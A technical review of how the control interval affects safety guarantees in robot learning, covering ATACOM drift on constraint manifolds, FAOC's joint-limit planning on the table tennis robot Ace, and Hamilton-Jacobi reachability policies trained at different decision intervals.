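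### A straight step inside a circle

Let the robot drive along the inside of the circle at speed v, with a velocity command that points exactly along the edge. After one interval it has moved vT in a straight line, and by Pythagoras its distance from the centre is √(r² + v²T²). It is outside the circle by about

(vT)²/(2r).

With v = 1 m/s, r = 0.5 m and T = 20 ms, one step leaves a drift of 0.4 mm. Without contraction, each step starts where the last one ended and adds about the same drift, so after one second, or 50 steps, the robot is about 20 mm outside the constraint surface.

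Contraction removes a fraction λT of the deviation in each step. The deviation e therefore follows

e_(k+1) = (1 − λT)·e_k + (vT)²/(2r),

and settles where the two effects balance, at

**e ≈ v²T/(2rλ).**

With λ = 10 per second, the settled deviation is 2 mm at T = 20 ms and 0.1 mm at T = 1 ms. The drift in a single step grows with T², but contraction also removes more in a longer step, so the settled deviation grows only in proportion to T.

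| Interval T | Drift per step | Share removed per step at λ = 10/s | Settled deviation at λ = 10/s | Settled deviation at λ = 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.001 mm | 1% | 0.1 mm | 0.001 mm |
| 5 ms | 0.025 mm | 5% | 0.5 mm | 0.025 mm |
| 20 ms | 0.4 mm | 20% | 2 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 100 ms | 10 mm | 100% | 10 mm | 10 mm |

As with the robot at the wall, a smaller physics step h doesn't change these numbers. Checking more often doesn't reveal a larger deviation either, because once the deviation has settled, the path between two samples is a chord of a slightly larger circle, and a chord is farthest from the center at its ends, where the samples are.

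Whether the drift causes a violation also depends on which way the surface curves. If the robot drives around the outside of a round obstacle, a straight step along the edge takes it away from the obstacle, so the drift uses up some free space but causes no violation.

Robots that receive acceleration commands drift much less. As with the cart's barrier function, an acceleration does not instantly affect a position limit, so ATACOM restricts g plus a multiple of its rate of change instead. Drift compensation then supplies the centripetal acceleration v²/r, here 2 m/s², that keeps the robot on its curve. Holding that acceleration for one 20 ms step leaves the robot less than 0.001 mm outside the limit.

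### Why contraction cannot be made arbitrarily strong

The formula for the settled deviation suggests raising λ. This works up to λ = 1/T, or 50 per second at T = 20 ms, where each correction removes all the existing deviation and leaves only the newest 0.4 mm of drift. Between 1/T and 2/T, each correction overshoots, but the deviation still settles. No stable gain can reduce the settled deviation below half of one step's drift, the value the formula gives at 2/T.

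The correction fails when the gain λ exceeds 2/T. Suppose the robot has to stay exactly on the circle, so contraction acts on both sides of it. With λ = 25 per second and T = 100 ms, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the robot swings from one side to the other with growing amplitude. If the robot only has to stay inside the circle, contraction switches off once it is back in, which stops the growth. The motion is still rough, because a robot 10 mm outside is pushed 25 mm inwards in a single step. The same gain is harmless at T = 20 ms, where each step removes half the deviation.

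The continuous-time theory sets no such upper limit on λ. Liu and colleagues prove that, if g is measured as a distance, a disturbance pushing the robot outwards at up to ω leaves a deviation of at most about ω/λ. For the circle, the hold pushes the robot outwards at v²T/(2r) on average, which is 20 mm/s at T = 20 ms. Dividing by λ = 10 per second gives the same 2 mm as before. A larger λ always helps in the theorem because contraction responds at every instant, but on the robot the contraction command is also held for T.

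Once λ is set to a sensible value, a safety margin can cover the remaining drift. If the controller uses a radius of 498 mm instead of 500 mm, the robot with the 2 mm deviation stays within the true limit. The designer has to add this margin because ATACOM's contraction term acts only after the robot has crossed the controller's boundary.

### The slack parameter

The function α determines how early the controller starts to restrict the agent. Liu and colleagues compare a linear version, α = βμ, with an exponential one, α = e^(βμ) − 1. In both, β sets the steepness.

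For a robot with velocity commands, the controller leaves the part of the action that runs along the limit unchanged. It multiplies the part that points towards the limit by

α/√(1 + α²).

This factor is close to 1 when the slack is large and falls to 0 at the limit. The smaller β is, the farther from the limit the robot starts to slow down.

That freedom requires a shorter interval. Near a flat wall, a robot that the agent tells to approach at speed v actually approaches at about βv times its distance. This is the barrier condition from the previous section with γ = βv, so the robot can step through the wall if βvT is greater than 1. For linear slack and v = 1 m/s, the trade-off is:

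| β | Speed allowed 10 mm from the wall | Speed allowed 100 mm from the wall | Longest safe interval T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre | 1% | 10% | 1,000 ms |
| 10 per metre | 10% | 71% | 100 ms |
| 50 per metre | 45% | 98% | 20 ms |
| 100 per metre | 71% | over 99% | 10 ms |

Exponential slack allows more speed at the same β, and its longest safe interval is about 10% shorter.

Liu and colleagues give the same advice without a formula. Steeper slack makes the permitted directions change more abruptly as the robot moves, so the controller has to recompute them more often. Very steep slack also makes inverting the matrix J numerically unstable.

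In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already looked for a slack function that restricts the agent less. Their "SoftCorner" version leaves actions almost unchanged until the robot is near the limit, and β again sets how sharply the restriction begins.

### What the experiments say about the interval

The 2024 paper tests the slack parameter on a simulated robot that moves in a plane under velocity control. The robot must reach a target without hitting a round obstacle or leaving a rectangular area. Liu and colleagues trained it using both slack functions at β = 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, with 25 random seeds per setting and a million decisions per run. The control frequency was 100 Hz throughout, so T was 10 ms.

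The robot never hit the obstacle during training in any setting. It learned to reach the target in every setting except linear slack with β = 0.3, which restricted it so much that it ran out of time. Exponential slack and larger values of β gave better rewards.

This is good evidence that ATACOM allows safe exploration at 100 Hz, but the task was easy for discrete steps. The walls were straight, and drift around a round obstacle carries the robot away from it. If the robot's top speed was about one unit of length per second, even β = 10 would have been safe at intervals up to roughly 90 ms. Testing a robot inside a circle at several control rates would have been harder.

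A task in the 2021 paper is closer to that case. A point has to move along a circle of radius 1 under acceleration control, while respecting a minimum height and speed limits. Liu and colleagues added the contraction term because, they say, discretising time causes a constraint violation at every step. In an illustration, 100 trajectories from different starting points all converge to a circle. During training with five learning algorithms, the largest values of the constraint function were a few hundredths.

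The controller had a perfect model of the robot, so tracking errors did not cause these violations. The violations still do not measure the effect of the interval alone, because the controller also clipped accelerations to a permitted range, which can push the point off the circle too. This early version also computed the slack by adding up its changes step by step, so the slack accumulated errors. The 2024 version recomputes the slack from the robot's position at every step.

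A second experiment in the 2024 paper examines drift compensation. A hand-written controller steered the robot between moving obstacles for 1,000 episodes per setting. With ten slow obstacles on fixed paths, the robot reached its target without a collision in every episode when ATACOM was given the obstacles' exact velocities. The success rate was 93% when ATACOM estimated the velocities from noisy positions at successive steps, and 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary at each step.

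Even with exact velocities, the success rate was 87% when ten obstacles moved up to 1.5 times as fast as the robot, because the robot could not move fast enough to compensate for their approach. Collisions also occurred when several obstacles closed in at once and no safe action existed.

In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues used longer intervals for other ATACOM experiments, running manipulation tasks at 30 Hz with 34 limits on a mobile robot that reached over a table or into a shelf. At that rate, the robot in the circle would settle 3.3 mm outside it. The real robot had no collisions in 25 trials at a shelf. In a simulated task with a moving person, the robot had an average of about nine collisions over two million training steps.

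In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues list the control interval first among ATACOM's limitations. They say they derived the method from "a time-continuous perspective", so it needs a high control frequency, and they leave a discrete-time version to future work. They attribute the few constraint violations by a simulated KUKA arm mainly to its 50 Hz control rate and to tracking errors.

### Several robots at once

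*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) extends ATACOM to groups of robots. A learned planner gives each robot a nearby target position and keeps it fixed for eight time steps, while a separate ATACOM controller on each robot recomputes its command at every step. The drift therefore depends on the length of a single time step rather than the eight-step interval between the planner's decisions.

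Each robot must keep a minimum distance from its neighbours, plus a braking distance that grows with the square of the closing speed. The controller treats the motion of the other robots as drift. Guo and colleagues prove that the group remains safe if every robot stays on its own constraint surface, but the proof holds only in continuous time.

The experiments measured the percentage of robots that stayed safe for a whole episode in six simulated tasks, four with robots on a flat plane and two with drones. The table shows the percentage that broke a limit, which is the remainder.

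| Task | Simple controller | With ATACOM | With ATACOM and learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 67.8% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| LidarTarget | 37.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| LidarLine | 66.7% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| LidarBicycle | 39.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| LinearDrone | 25.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| CrazyFlie | 25.8% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The full method stays under 2% in every task. Guo and colleagues name four causes for the remaining violations:

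1. Each discrete integration step moves the robot slightly off its surface, by an amount that shrinks with the step size.
2. Each controller considers only the three nearest neighbours. When another robot becomes one of the three, its limit may already be violated.
3. A robot can be at more limits than it has independent commands, and the controller then finds only the best compromise.
4. Robots estimate their neighbours' states from local observations, which contain errors.

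They do not measure how much each cause contributes, but the table gives some indication. Adding the planner cut violations in LidarSpread by a factor of 14 while the safety controller stayed the same, so many of the violations must have arisen in situations that better planning avoids, such as crowds. Crowding makes the second and third causes more likely, but it also keeps robots close to their limits, where the drift from discrete steps causes violations.

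Repeating the test with a shorter time step, while holding each planned position for the same number of seconds, would isolate the first cause. The test should also record the violation depth.

Shorter steps require more controller calls per simulated second, and these calls take less computing time with ATACOM than with a filter that solves a quadratic program. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on the same graphics processor, training with ATACOM ran about 14 times as fast as with such a filter.

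### Restricting only the actions that approach a limit

The original ATACOM slows motion away from a limit as much as motion towards it. When a robot at the edge of the circle tries to steer inwards, ATACOM suppresses the inward part of its action, and only contraction brings the robot back.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) removed this symmetry. Its controller first compensates for drift, then checks for each limit whether the agent's action would raise the constraint function. It ignores the limits where the action would lower the function and applies the usual restriction to the rest.

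For the robot in the circle, this lets the agent itself cancel the drift. A straight 20 mm step that starts on the edge also ends on the edge if it points about 1.1° inwards. The original controller suppresses this small correction almost completely at the edge, but the directional one lets it through.

Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions on a simulated KUKA arm and a simpler planar arm that play air hockey, and on a drone that follows a moving target around an obstacle. They used 15 random seeds per experiment and measured violations by summing the positive values of the constraint function over an episode. Violations stayed close to zero with both versions, and the directional version generally produced fewer or about as many, except in the first epochs of training, when the agent moved more freely.

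The agents also learned faster with the directional version. On the KUKA arm, they hit the puck harder. Magliano and colleagues note that the faster motion may cause small violations because the controller's model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller. Their safety argument still assumes a perfect model and does not cover discrete steps. As in the safety benchmarks, the sum of violations depends on the number of decisions per second, so it can be compared within these experiments but not with results from other papers.

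A further test varied β on the planar arm and the drone, with five seeds per value. The directional version kept its performance at low values of β, where the original lost some. This could help robots with slow controllers, because at 1 m/s, lowering β from 50 to 10 per metre extends the longest safe step at a flat wall from 20 to 100 ms. Inside the circle, however, a robot steering exactly along the edge would still drift 10 mm outwards in each 100 ms step.

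## Joint limits on a robot arm: checking intermediate points within each decision

ATACOM drifts because the controller holds a command while the constraint surface curves away from it. The limits on a single joint of a robot arm are simpler, since each is a fixed range. The joint's commanded motion is also known in advance, so a planner can choose one that stays within the limits throughout the decision interval.

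### Legal actions with no way out

A joint has a range of positions q, a top speed v and a maximum acceleration a. Most arms also limit the *jerk* j, the rate at which the acceleration changes, because sudden changes in force strain the motors and moving parts. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists these limits for the Franka Research 3, an arm with seven joints. The first joint can turn 2.90 rad either way, with a maximum speed of 2.62 rad/s, acceleration of 10 rad/s² and jerk of 5,000 rad/s³. If a command exceeds any of these limits, the robot aborts the motion immediately.

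A joint can be within all four limits and still be certain to exceed one. Suppose the first joint is 0.2 rad from the end of its range and moving towards it at 2.62 rad/s. Braking at 10 rad/s² takes v²/2a = 0.34 rad, so the joint will overrun its range whatever the agent does now. The mistake was an earlier action that broke no limit when the agent took it.

The jerk limit has the same effect on speed. If the joint is accelerating at 10 rad/s², its acceleration needs at least 2 ms to fall to zero, and the speed rises by another a²/2j = 0.01 rad/s in that time. With this acceleration, a joint moving at 2.615 rad/s is still below its limit of 2.62 rad/s but can no longer avoid exceeding it.

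Franka Robotics deals with the first problem by lowering the speed limit towards the ends of the range. At a distance d from the end, the joint may approach at no more than

√(2·a_dec·d) − v_offset,

with a_dec = 6 rad/s² and v_offset = 0.66 rad/s for the first joint. At 0.2 rad from the end, this allows 0.89 rad/s, although a joint that brakes at 10 rad/s² could still stop from 2 rad/s. In the last 36 mrad, the joint may not move towards the end at all. A planner that computes what the joint can still do needs less reserve.

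### One decision, four constraint points, 32 commands

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes such a planner, called FAOC (Feasible Action for Optimal Control). It runs on Ace, a table tennis robot with two sliding and six rotating joints. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace in full.

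Every 32 ms, the agent chooses a *waypoint* for each joint, meaning the position and velocity the joint should have 32 ms later. The planner divides the 32 ms into four intervals of 8 ms and imposes the joint's limits at the boundaries between them. The low-level controller takes a new reference position every 1 ms, so each decision produces 32 commands per joint. The planner doesn't revise these commands once they are under way.

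The jerk is constant within each 8 ms interval. With Δ = 8 ms, integrating it three times gives the state at the end of the interval:

q′ = q + Δ·v + (Δ²/2)·a + (Δ³/6)·j

v′ = v + Δ·a + (Δ²/2)·j

a′ = a + Δ·j

Control engineers call this chain from jerk to position a *triple integrator*. Compared with zero jerk, a jerk of 500 rad/s³ adds 4 rad/s² to the acceleration, 0.016 rad/s to the speed and 0.04 mrad to the position in one interval. Unlike semi-implicit Euler, these equations have no integration error at any step size.

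Several sequences of four jerks usually lead to the same waypoint. The planner solves a small quadratic program to find the one with the smallest sum of squared jerks.

Dividing the decision interval also gives the agent more control. With a single constant jerk over 32 ms, the agent can choose only one number, which can't set both the position and the velocity at the end. Richter and colleagues derive a condition for the waypoints to fill a two-dimensional region, and for this joint model it requires at least two intervals.

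### The maximal controlled invariant set

FAOC uses the *maximal controlled invariant set* to exclude states from which a limit violation is unavoidable. This is the largest set of states (q, v, a) within the limits such that, from every state in the set, at least one permitted jerk keeps the next state in the set.

In principle, one can find the set by elimination, starting with all states that respect the limits and repeatedly deleting those from which every permitted jerk leads outside the remaining states, until there are none left to delete. The state of the joint that is 0.2 rad from its limit at 2.62 rad/s is deleted in the twelfth round, because full braking keeps the joint within its range for only 11 steps of 8 ms.

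If the acceleration could change instantly, the set would have a simple description. A state would belong to it if full braking kept the joint within its range after any number of steps:

q + kΔ·v − (kΔ)²·a_max/2 ≤ q_max for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The mirrored condition would apply at the lower end, along with the ordinary speed limit. A jerk limit adds a third dimension to the set and makes its boundaries more complicated. Richter and colleagues compute this set once, before the robot runs.

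The planner requires every 32 ms segment to end inside this set, so the next decision always has at least one legal continuation that also ends inside the set. The same guarantee therefore holds for every later decision, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

### From the agent's output to a reachable waypoint

The waypoints a joint can reach form a small polygon in the plane of position and velocity. The polygon moves and changes shape with the joint's state. With an acceleration of up to 10 rad/s², a joint can change its velocity by at most 0.32 rad/s within 32 ms, and its position by at most 5.1 mrad compared with coasting. The agent's output, however, consists of two numbers between −1 and 1 for each joint, so it always lies in the same square.

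The mapping from the square to the polygon has four steps:

1. Draw a line from the centre of the square through the agent's output to the edge, and note what fraction of the way the output lies.
2. Convert the direction of this line into a direction in the polygon by multiplying it by a fixed matrix Φ.
3. Start from a point well inside the polygon and follow the new direction to the polygon's edge.
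4. Place the waypoint at the same fraction of that distance.

For the output (0.5, 0.25), the line meets the edge of the square at (1, 0.5). The fraction is one half, so the waypoint lies halfway between the polygon's interior point and its edge.

Every output therefore gives a reachable waypoint, and every reachable waypoint comes from exactly one output. If the software clipped unreachable waypoints instead, many outputs would produce the same motion, and the agent would waste trials on differences that have no effect.

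The matrix Φ compensates for the shape of the polygon, whose speed range is about 60 times as wide as its position range in the units used here. If the mapping kept the square's directions unchanged, most waypoints would crowd into narrow parts of the polygon. Richter and colleagues compute Φ in advance from ellipsoids that approximate the two shapes.

They also note that the mapping guarantees a legal plan only for the current decision. The guarantee for later decisions comes from the invariant set, so an engineer who uses the mapping without that set could still move a joint into a state from which no legal plan exists.

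### What can happen between the constraint points

If the planner imposed the limits only at the end of each 32 ms decision, the first section's bound aT²/8 would allow a joint accelerating at 10 rad/s² to pass its position limit by up to 1.28 mrad between checks. With constraint points every 8 ms, the bound is 0.08 mrad. At the tip of an arm that reaches 1 m from the joint, these angles correspond to about 1.3 mm and 0.08 mm.

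Only position and velocity can exceed their limits between the points. Jerk is constant within an interval, so acceleration changes linearly and is largest at one end. Velocity follows a parabola, which can peak inside the interval. For example, if acceleration falls from +10 to −10 rad/s² over 8 ms, velocity rises by 0.02 rad/s and then returns to its starting value.

Such a peak would hardly harm the arm, but it can make the arm stop. Richter (2026) explains why in the patent application *Method and Apparatus for Low-Complexity Trajectory Planning*. The motor controller receives a series of positions and estimates the velocity from *backward differences*, (q_k − q_(k−1))/1 ms. It estimates acceleration and jerk from differences of these differences. If any estimate exceeds its bound, the controller can no longer guarantee safe operation and may stop the system.

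To prevent violations between the 8 ms points, FAOC slightly tightens the position and velocity limits at those points. According to Richter and colleagues, the samples taken every 1 ms, the rate at which the joint receives commands, then never violate the original position limits, and the backward differences never violate the limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk.

Their paper doesn't state how much they tighten the limits, but the figures above show that, with 10 rad/s², a reserve of 0.08 mrad in position and 0.02 rad/s in speed keeps the whole planned curve within its limits. The backward differences then stay within the limits too, because each is an average of the true velocity, acceleration or jerk over the last 1 to 3 ms, and an average can't exceed the largest value. For the Franka joint, the speed reserve is less than 1% of the speed limit.

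The guarantee covers the planned motion, but the physical joint may deviate from the plan. According to the *Supplementary Information* to the paper on Ace, the agent receives the planned end state of the previous segment rather than measured joint positions. Tracking errors therefore can't make later plans violate the limits, but later plans don't correct those errors either.

Dürr and colleagues report that Ace's joints follow their reference positions with a delay of less than 5 ms. At 2 rad/s, a 5 ms delay puts a joint 10 mrad behind its reference, more than a hundred times the 0.08 mrad excursion. A pure delay doesn't break a fixed position limit, because the joint passes through the same positions slightly later. But a joint that overshoots its reference can break the limit, and only a margin based on measured tracking errors would allow for the overshoot.

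### Finer points and a more complex set

The planner could also impose the limits at every 1 ms command. Richter and colleagues decided against this because each plan would have 32 intervals instead of four, and the invariant set would become much more complex. Both would slow a calculation that has to finish in real time.

As the simplified set above shows, the complexity arises because each braking step k, until the joint stops, adds a condition and therefore a flat face to the set's boundary. The Franka joint takes 262 ms to stop from its top speed.

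| Spacing of constraint points | Largest position excursion | Largest speed excess | Braking conditions at each end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ms | 1.28 mrad | 0.08 rad/s | 8 |
| 8 ms | 0.08 mrad | 0.02 rad/s | 33 |
| 1 ms | 0.001 mrad | under 0.001 rad/s | 262 |

The excursions in the table are for constant jerk between points, with no tightening of the limits. The real set has a third dimension, so it needs more conditions than the last column shows.

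At 8 ms, tightening the limits reduces the joint's range very little. The coarser spacing also makes the joint somewhat less agile. The Franka joint's jerk limit would allow it to fully reverse its acceleration in 4 ms, but if the jerk has to stay constant for 8 ms, the reversal takes at least 8 ms.

Richter adds a practical reason to separate the two rates. A manufacturer may increase the rate at which a motor controller takes commands. A planner tied to that rate would then have to solve a larger problem in the same time. With separate rates, the planner only has to sample the same curve more often.

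### Kiemel and Kröger's permitted range

An earlier method, presented in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2020), has no intermediate points. At each decision, the software calculates the range of accelerations allowed for each joint at the next decision. The agent outputs one number between −1 and 1 per joint, and the software maps it linearly to this range. Between the two decisions, the acceleration changes linearly, so the jerk is constant.

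The range contains the accelerations that satisfy all four limits. The jerk limit restricts how much the acceleration can change in one interval, and the acceleration limit sets its maximum and minimum. The velocity and position limits exclude any acceleration after which even the hardest permitted braking would be too late to prevent a violation. The range serves the same purpose as the invariant set, but the robot calculates it from formulas at every decision, whereas the invariant set is computed in advance.

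Kiemel and Kröger handle position limits in continuous time. A joint approaching the end of its range usually turns around between two decisions, so they calculate the acceleration at which the turning point would lie exactly on the limit. With 10 decisions per second and an acceleration of 10 rad/s², checking only at the decisions could miss an excursion of 12.5 mrad.

According to the documentation of the code for *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, at least one permitted acceleration exists at all times. The user can choose any decision interval, as long as it stays constant.

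Kiemel and Kröger's method is at least as strict as FAOC about limits between decisions, and it needs no reserve because it calculates the turning point directly. Its weakness is that the agent has only one number per joint to shape each segment.

### What the experiments measured

Richter and colleagues tested whether having the agent choose a second number helps. In simulated table tennis, they compared FAOC with three versions of Kiemel and Kröger's method, in which the agent chose only a position, only a velocity or only an acceleration. A fifth controller let the agent choose any position and velocity in the joint's full range, and its planner then came as close to that choice as the limits allowed. They trained five agents with each controller and used 1,000 shots for each evaluation.

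FAOC agents learned fastest and returned significantly more balls than the others, with more topspin and higher ball speed. Backspin and aim did not differ significantly. Three of the five agents that chose only an acceleration returned fewer than half of the balls. With larger networks and a stronger learning algorithm, all the controllers improved and the differences shrank, but no other controller was significantly better than FAOC on any measure.

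In another test, the agents decided only every 128 ms. FAOC kept most of its performance while the other controllers lost more, and it was significantly better in 13 pairwise comparisons, up from 8 at 32 ms. Intermediate points also matter more at this interval. If limits were imposed only every 128 ms, a joint could overshoot by 20 mrad, but points every 8 ms would still keep the overshoot to 0.08 mrad.

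Richter and colleagues do not report violation counts for any of these experiments. All five controllers enforce the joint limits by design, so the comparison shows how well agents learn under such limits but does not separately test whether the limits hold. A separate test could log the measured joint positions on the robot at 1 kHz and compare them with the original limits.

The calculations use little of the available time. Over 25,000 control cycles on a desktop processor, mapping the agent's output took an average of 22.5 µs per joint, and solving for the jerks took 2.5 µs. The slowest complete cycle for one joint took 92 µs. With the eight joints spread over four processor cores, a cycle took 72 µs on average and 466 µs at worst, which is less than 1.5% of the 32 ms between decisions.

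The *Supplementary Information* reports a test in which agents trained at different decision rates faced 139 serves and 484 strokes recorded from human players. Agents that decided every 32 ms returned more balls than those that decided twice, half or a quarter as often, so using the spare time to decide more often isn't worthwhile. A higher rate probably does worse because it spreads the same shot over more decisions, which makes learning harder.

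### Collisions on the real robot

Limits on single joints don't stop the arm from hitting the table or itself, because collisions depend on the positions of all the joints together. The safe combinations of positions don't form the convex shape that the mapping requires, so Ace checks for collisions after planning. For each 32 ms segment, it also calculates a *reset trajectory* that would bring the arm to rest from the end of the segment. It executes the segment only if both are collision-free. Otherwise the arm follows the previous segment's reset trajectory, which has already passed the check.

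Dürr and colleagues base this safeguard on Kiemel and Kröger's later paper, *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021). The method applies the invariant set to collisions by ensuring that the robot never starts a motion without a safe way to end it. This takes far longer to compute than the joint limits. Calculating the reset trajectory takes about 1 ms and checking for collisions about 1.5 ms, of the 5 ms available for each decision.

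The racket reached its highest recorded speed, 19.8 m/s, during a reset motion, compared with at most 11.5 m/s when hitting the ball.

In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026. The matches show that a robot can play at this level while its planner enforces joint limits at every decision, but match scores don't measure how closely the joints followed the planned motion.

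## Learned avoidance policies: varying the decision interval in training

A planner can compute in advance which states still allow a single joint to stop in time. Computing which states still allow two cars to pass each other on a narrow road without colliding is much harder, because each state consists of ten numbers: each car's two position coordinates, heading, speed and steering angle. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate whether a robot can still avoid a collision, and the decision interval T affects how well this training works.

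### A value for each state

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest margin the robot will have from x onward if it acts as well as possible. The margin is ℓ(x) = −g(x), where g is the constraint function, so it is positive while the robot respects the limit.

For the cart approaching a wall, V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 1 m/s and 150 mm from the wall, V is 50 mm. At the same speed and 80 mm from the wall, V is −20 mm, because the cart would go 20 mm past the limit even under full braking.

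A positive value means that some policy avoids the violation. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses this definition for walking robots. If wind or another driver can interfere, the calculation assumes the worst disturbance at every moment.

The classical method computes V at every point of a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, a three-dimensional state requires a million values, but the ten-dimensional state of the two cars requires 10²⁰. A neural network can instead learn V from sampled states.

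### How a network learns the value

Let x′ be the state one decision after x. If the robot has K decisions in total, the value at decision k is

V(x, k) = min{ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(x′, k+1)},

where u is the robot's action and d the disturbance. The calculation starts at the end, where V(x, K) = ℓ(x), and works backwards. At each step, the value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the robot can secure for the next decision.

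The number of steps in this calculation depends on T. For example, the cart that is 80 mm from the wall crosses the limit after about 111 ms under full braking. At T = 20 ms, the value of its state becomes negative after six backward steps. At T = 1 ms, this takes 111 steps, and the network can add an error at each one.

Without a fixed end time, the same equation has wrong solutions. If V is −1 m everywhere and ℓ never falls below −1 m, both sides agree, even for a cart that is standing still far from the wall. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Without disturbances, the equation becomes

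V(x) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·min{ℓ(x), max_u V(x′)}.

Each update now shrinks any error in V by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. However, the present margin also counts towards the value, so a state from which a collision is certain can get a positive value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a different update that has a single solution and keeps the original meaning of the value's sign.

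All these equations evaluate ℓ only at decisions, so the learned value does not reflect excursions between them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) treats the discrete-time and continuous-time safe sets as approximately equal "with engineering precision", but whether they are close enough depends on T.

### Training at different decision intervals

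*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much T matters. For many robots, the best emergency action in continuous time is always an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering, and the method relies on this. For each control, the software simulates one step with the highest setting and one with the lowest, then picks the setting that leads to the higher value. A second network learns to imitate these choices.

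Training runs backwards through the episode in short windows. Before moving to an earlier window, the software corrects the value network using simulated runs of the learned policy. The short windows and the corrections both limit the build-up of errors. In the two-car task described below, the policy succeeded from 99.71% of starting states with the full method, 65.57% without the corrections and 9.32% with one network for the whole episode.

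#### A car and a robot arm

Feng and colleagues first varied T for two small systems for which a grid method can compute the true safe states. One is a car that drives at a constant 1 m/s, turns at up to 1 rad/s and has to reach a target without hitting any of five round obstacles. The other is a two-link arm that has to avoid unsafe states.

Each policy acted in the test at the same interval T used in its training, but the test physics always ran at the same small step. Differences between the policies therefore come from training and acting less often, not from coarser test physics. Feng and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of truly safe states from which the learned policy succeeds. Coverage stayed close to the optimum at every interval except 0.5 s.

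With a 0.5 s decision interval, the car travels 0.5 m and can turn by 29° from one decision to the next. The smallest obstacle is 0.5 m across, so the car can be on one side of it at one decision and on the other side at the next. Some of the loss at 0.5 s could come from crossings that went undetected in training and some from steering too late, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

#### Two cars in a narrow passage

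The third system is the pair of cars, which drive towards each other past a stranded vehicle. One has to give way early so that both can reach their goals within 8 s. Feng and colleagues tested each policy from 20,000 starting states. "Safe" here means that both cars reach their goals without a collision.

| Decision interval T | False safe rate | False unsafe rate | Success rate | Failures in 20,000 | Training time |
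|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 s | 100% | 0% | 82.01% | 3,598 | 1.9 h |
| 0.05 s | 100% | 0% | 99.71% | 58 | 1.1 h |
| 0.075 s | 100% | 0% | 93.49% | 1,302 | 0.9 h |
| 0.1 s | 100% | 0% | 96.31% | 738 | 0.8 h |
| 0.125 s | 100% | 0% | 99.99% | 2 | 0.7 h |
| 0.15 s | 100% | 0% | 99.98% | 4 | 0.6 h |
| 0.3 s | 0% | 100% | 78.75% | 4,250 | 0.6 h |

The false safe rate, the share of failed runs that the value network had classified as safe, is a poor measure of the network's quality here. The cars start far apart, at low speed and facing their goals, so every start is safe for a good enough policy. A network that correctly classifies all of them as safe gets a false safe rate of 100% as soon as the policy fails once. At 0.3 s, the rate was 0% because the network classified every start as unsafe, including the 15,750 from which the policy succeeded.

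Feng and colleagues conclude that intervals of 0.1 to 0.15 s best balance success against training time. The table supports this for 0.125 and 0.15 s, but at 0.1 s the policy failed almost 13 times as often as at 0.05 s. The success rate also falls and then rises between 0.05 and 0.125 s, which suggests that chance in training accounts for some of the differences. The table doesn't show how much the results varied across repeated training runs.

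The poor results at both ends are easier to explain. At 0.3 s, comparing two extreme actions over one long step is a poor way to find the best action. At 0.025 s, the 8 s episode has 320 decisions, so errors pass through more backward steps. The two simulated actions also lead to almost the same next state, so small errors in the value network can reverse their ranking. Feng and colleagues state that the test physics ran at a fixed small step only for the first two systems, so coarser physics may also have affected the results in this table.

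#### Changing the interval after training

Each policy acted at the same interval it was trained at, so the results don't show what happens when a trained policy has to act less often. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) tested this on a real robot that plugs in an industrial connector. The policy succeeded in 80% of 50 attempts at 50 Hz. When it acted less often and the robot carried out the steps in between without new feedback, success fell to 36% at 30 Hz, 20% at 15 Hz and 12% at 1 Hz, with 25 attempts at each rate.

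By contrast, *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) found that varying the time step in testing from 0.0005 to 0.05 time units had little effect. It measured the total cost of a simulated task, whereas a connector has to fit exactly.

### Why short intervals make actions hard to compare

The proof by Tallec and colleagues that the differences between actions shrink in proportion to T takes only a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. If r is the reward per second and F(s, a) is the rate at which the state changes, then

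Q(s, a) = r(s, a)·T + γ^T·V(s′), with s′ ≈ s + F(s, a)·T.

Here V(s) is the expected total reward from state s, and γ is the discount per second. The next state s′ differs from s by an amount proportional to T, so for a smooth V, V(s′) differs from V(s) by an amount proportional to T as well. The difference between two actions is therefore approximately

T·[r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₂) + ∇V·(F(s, a₁) − F(s, a₂))].

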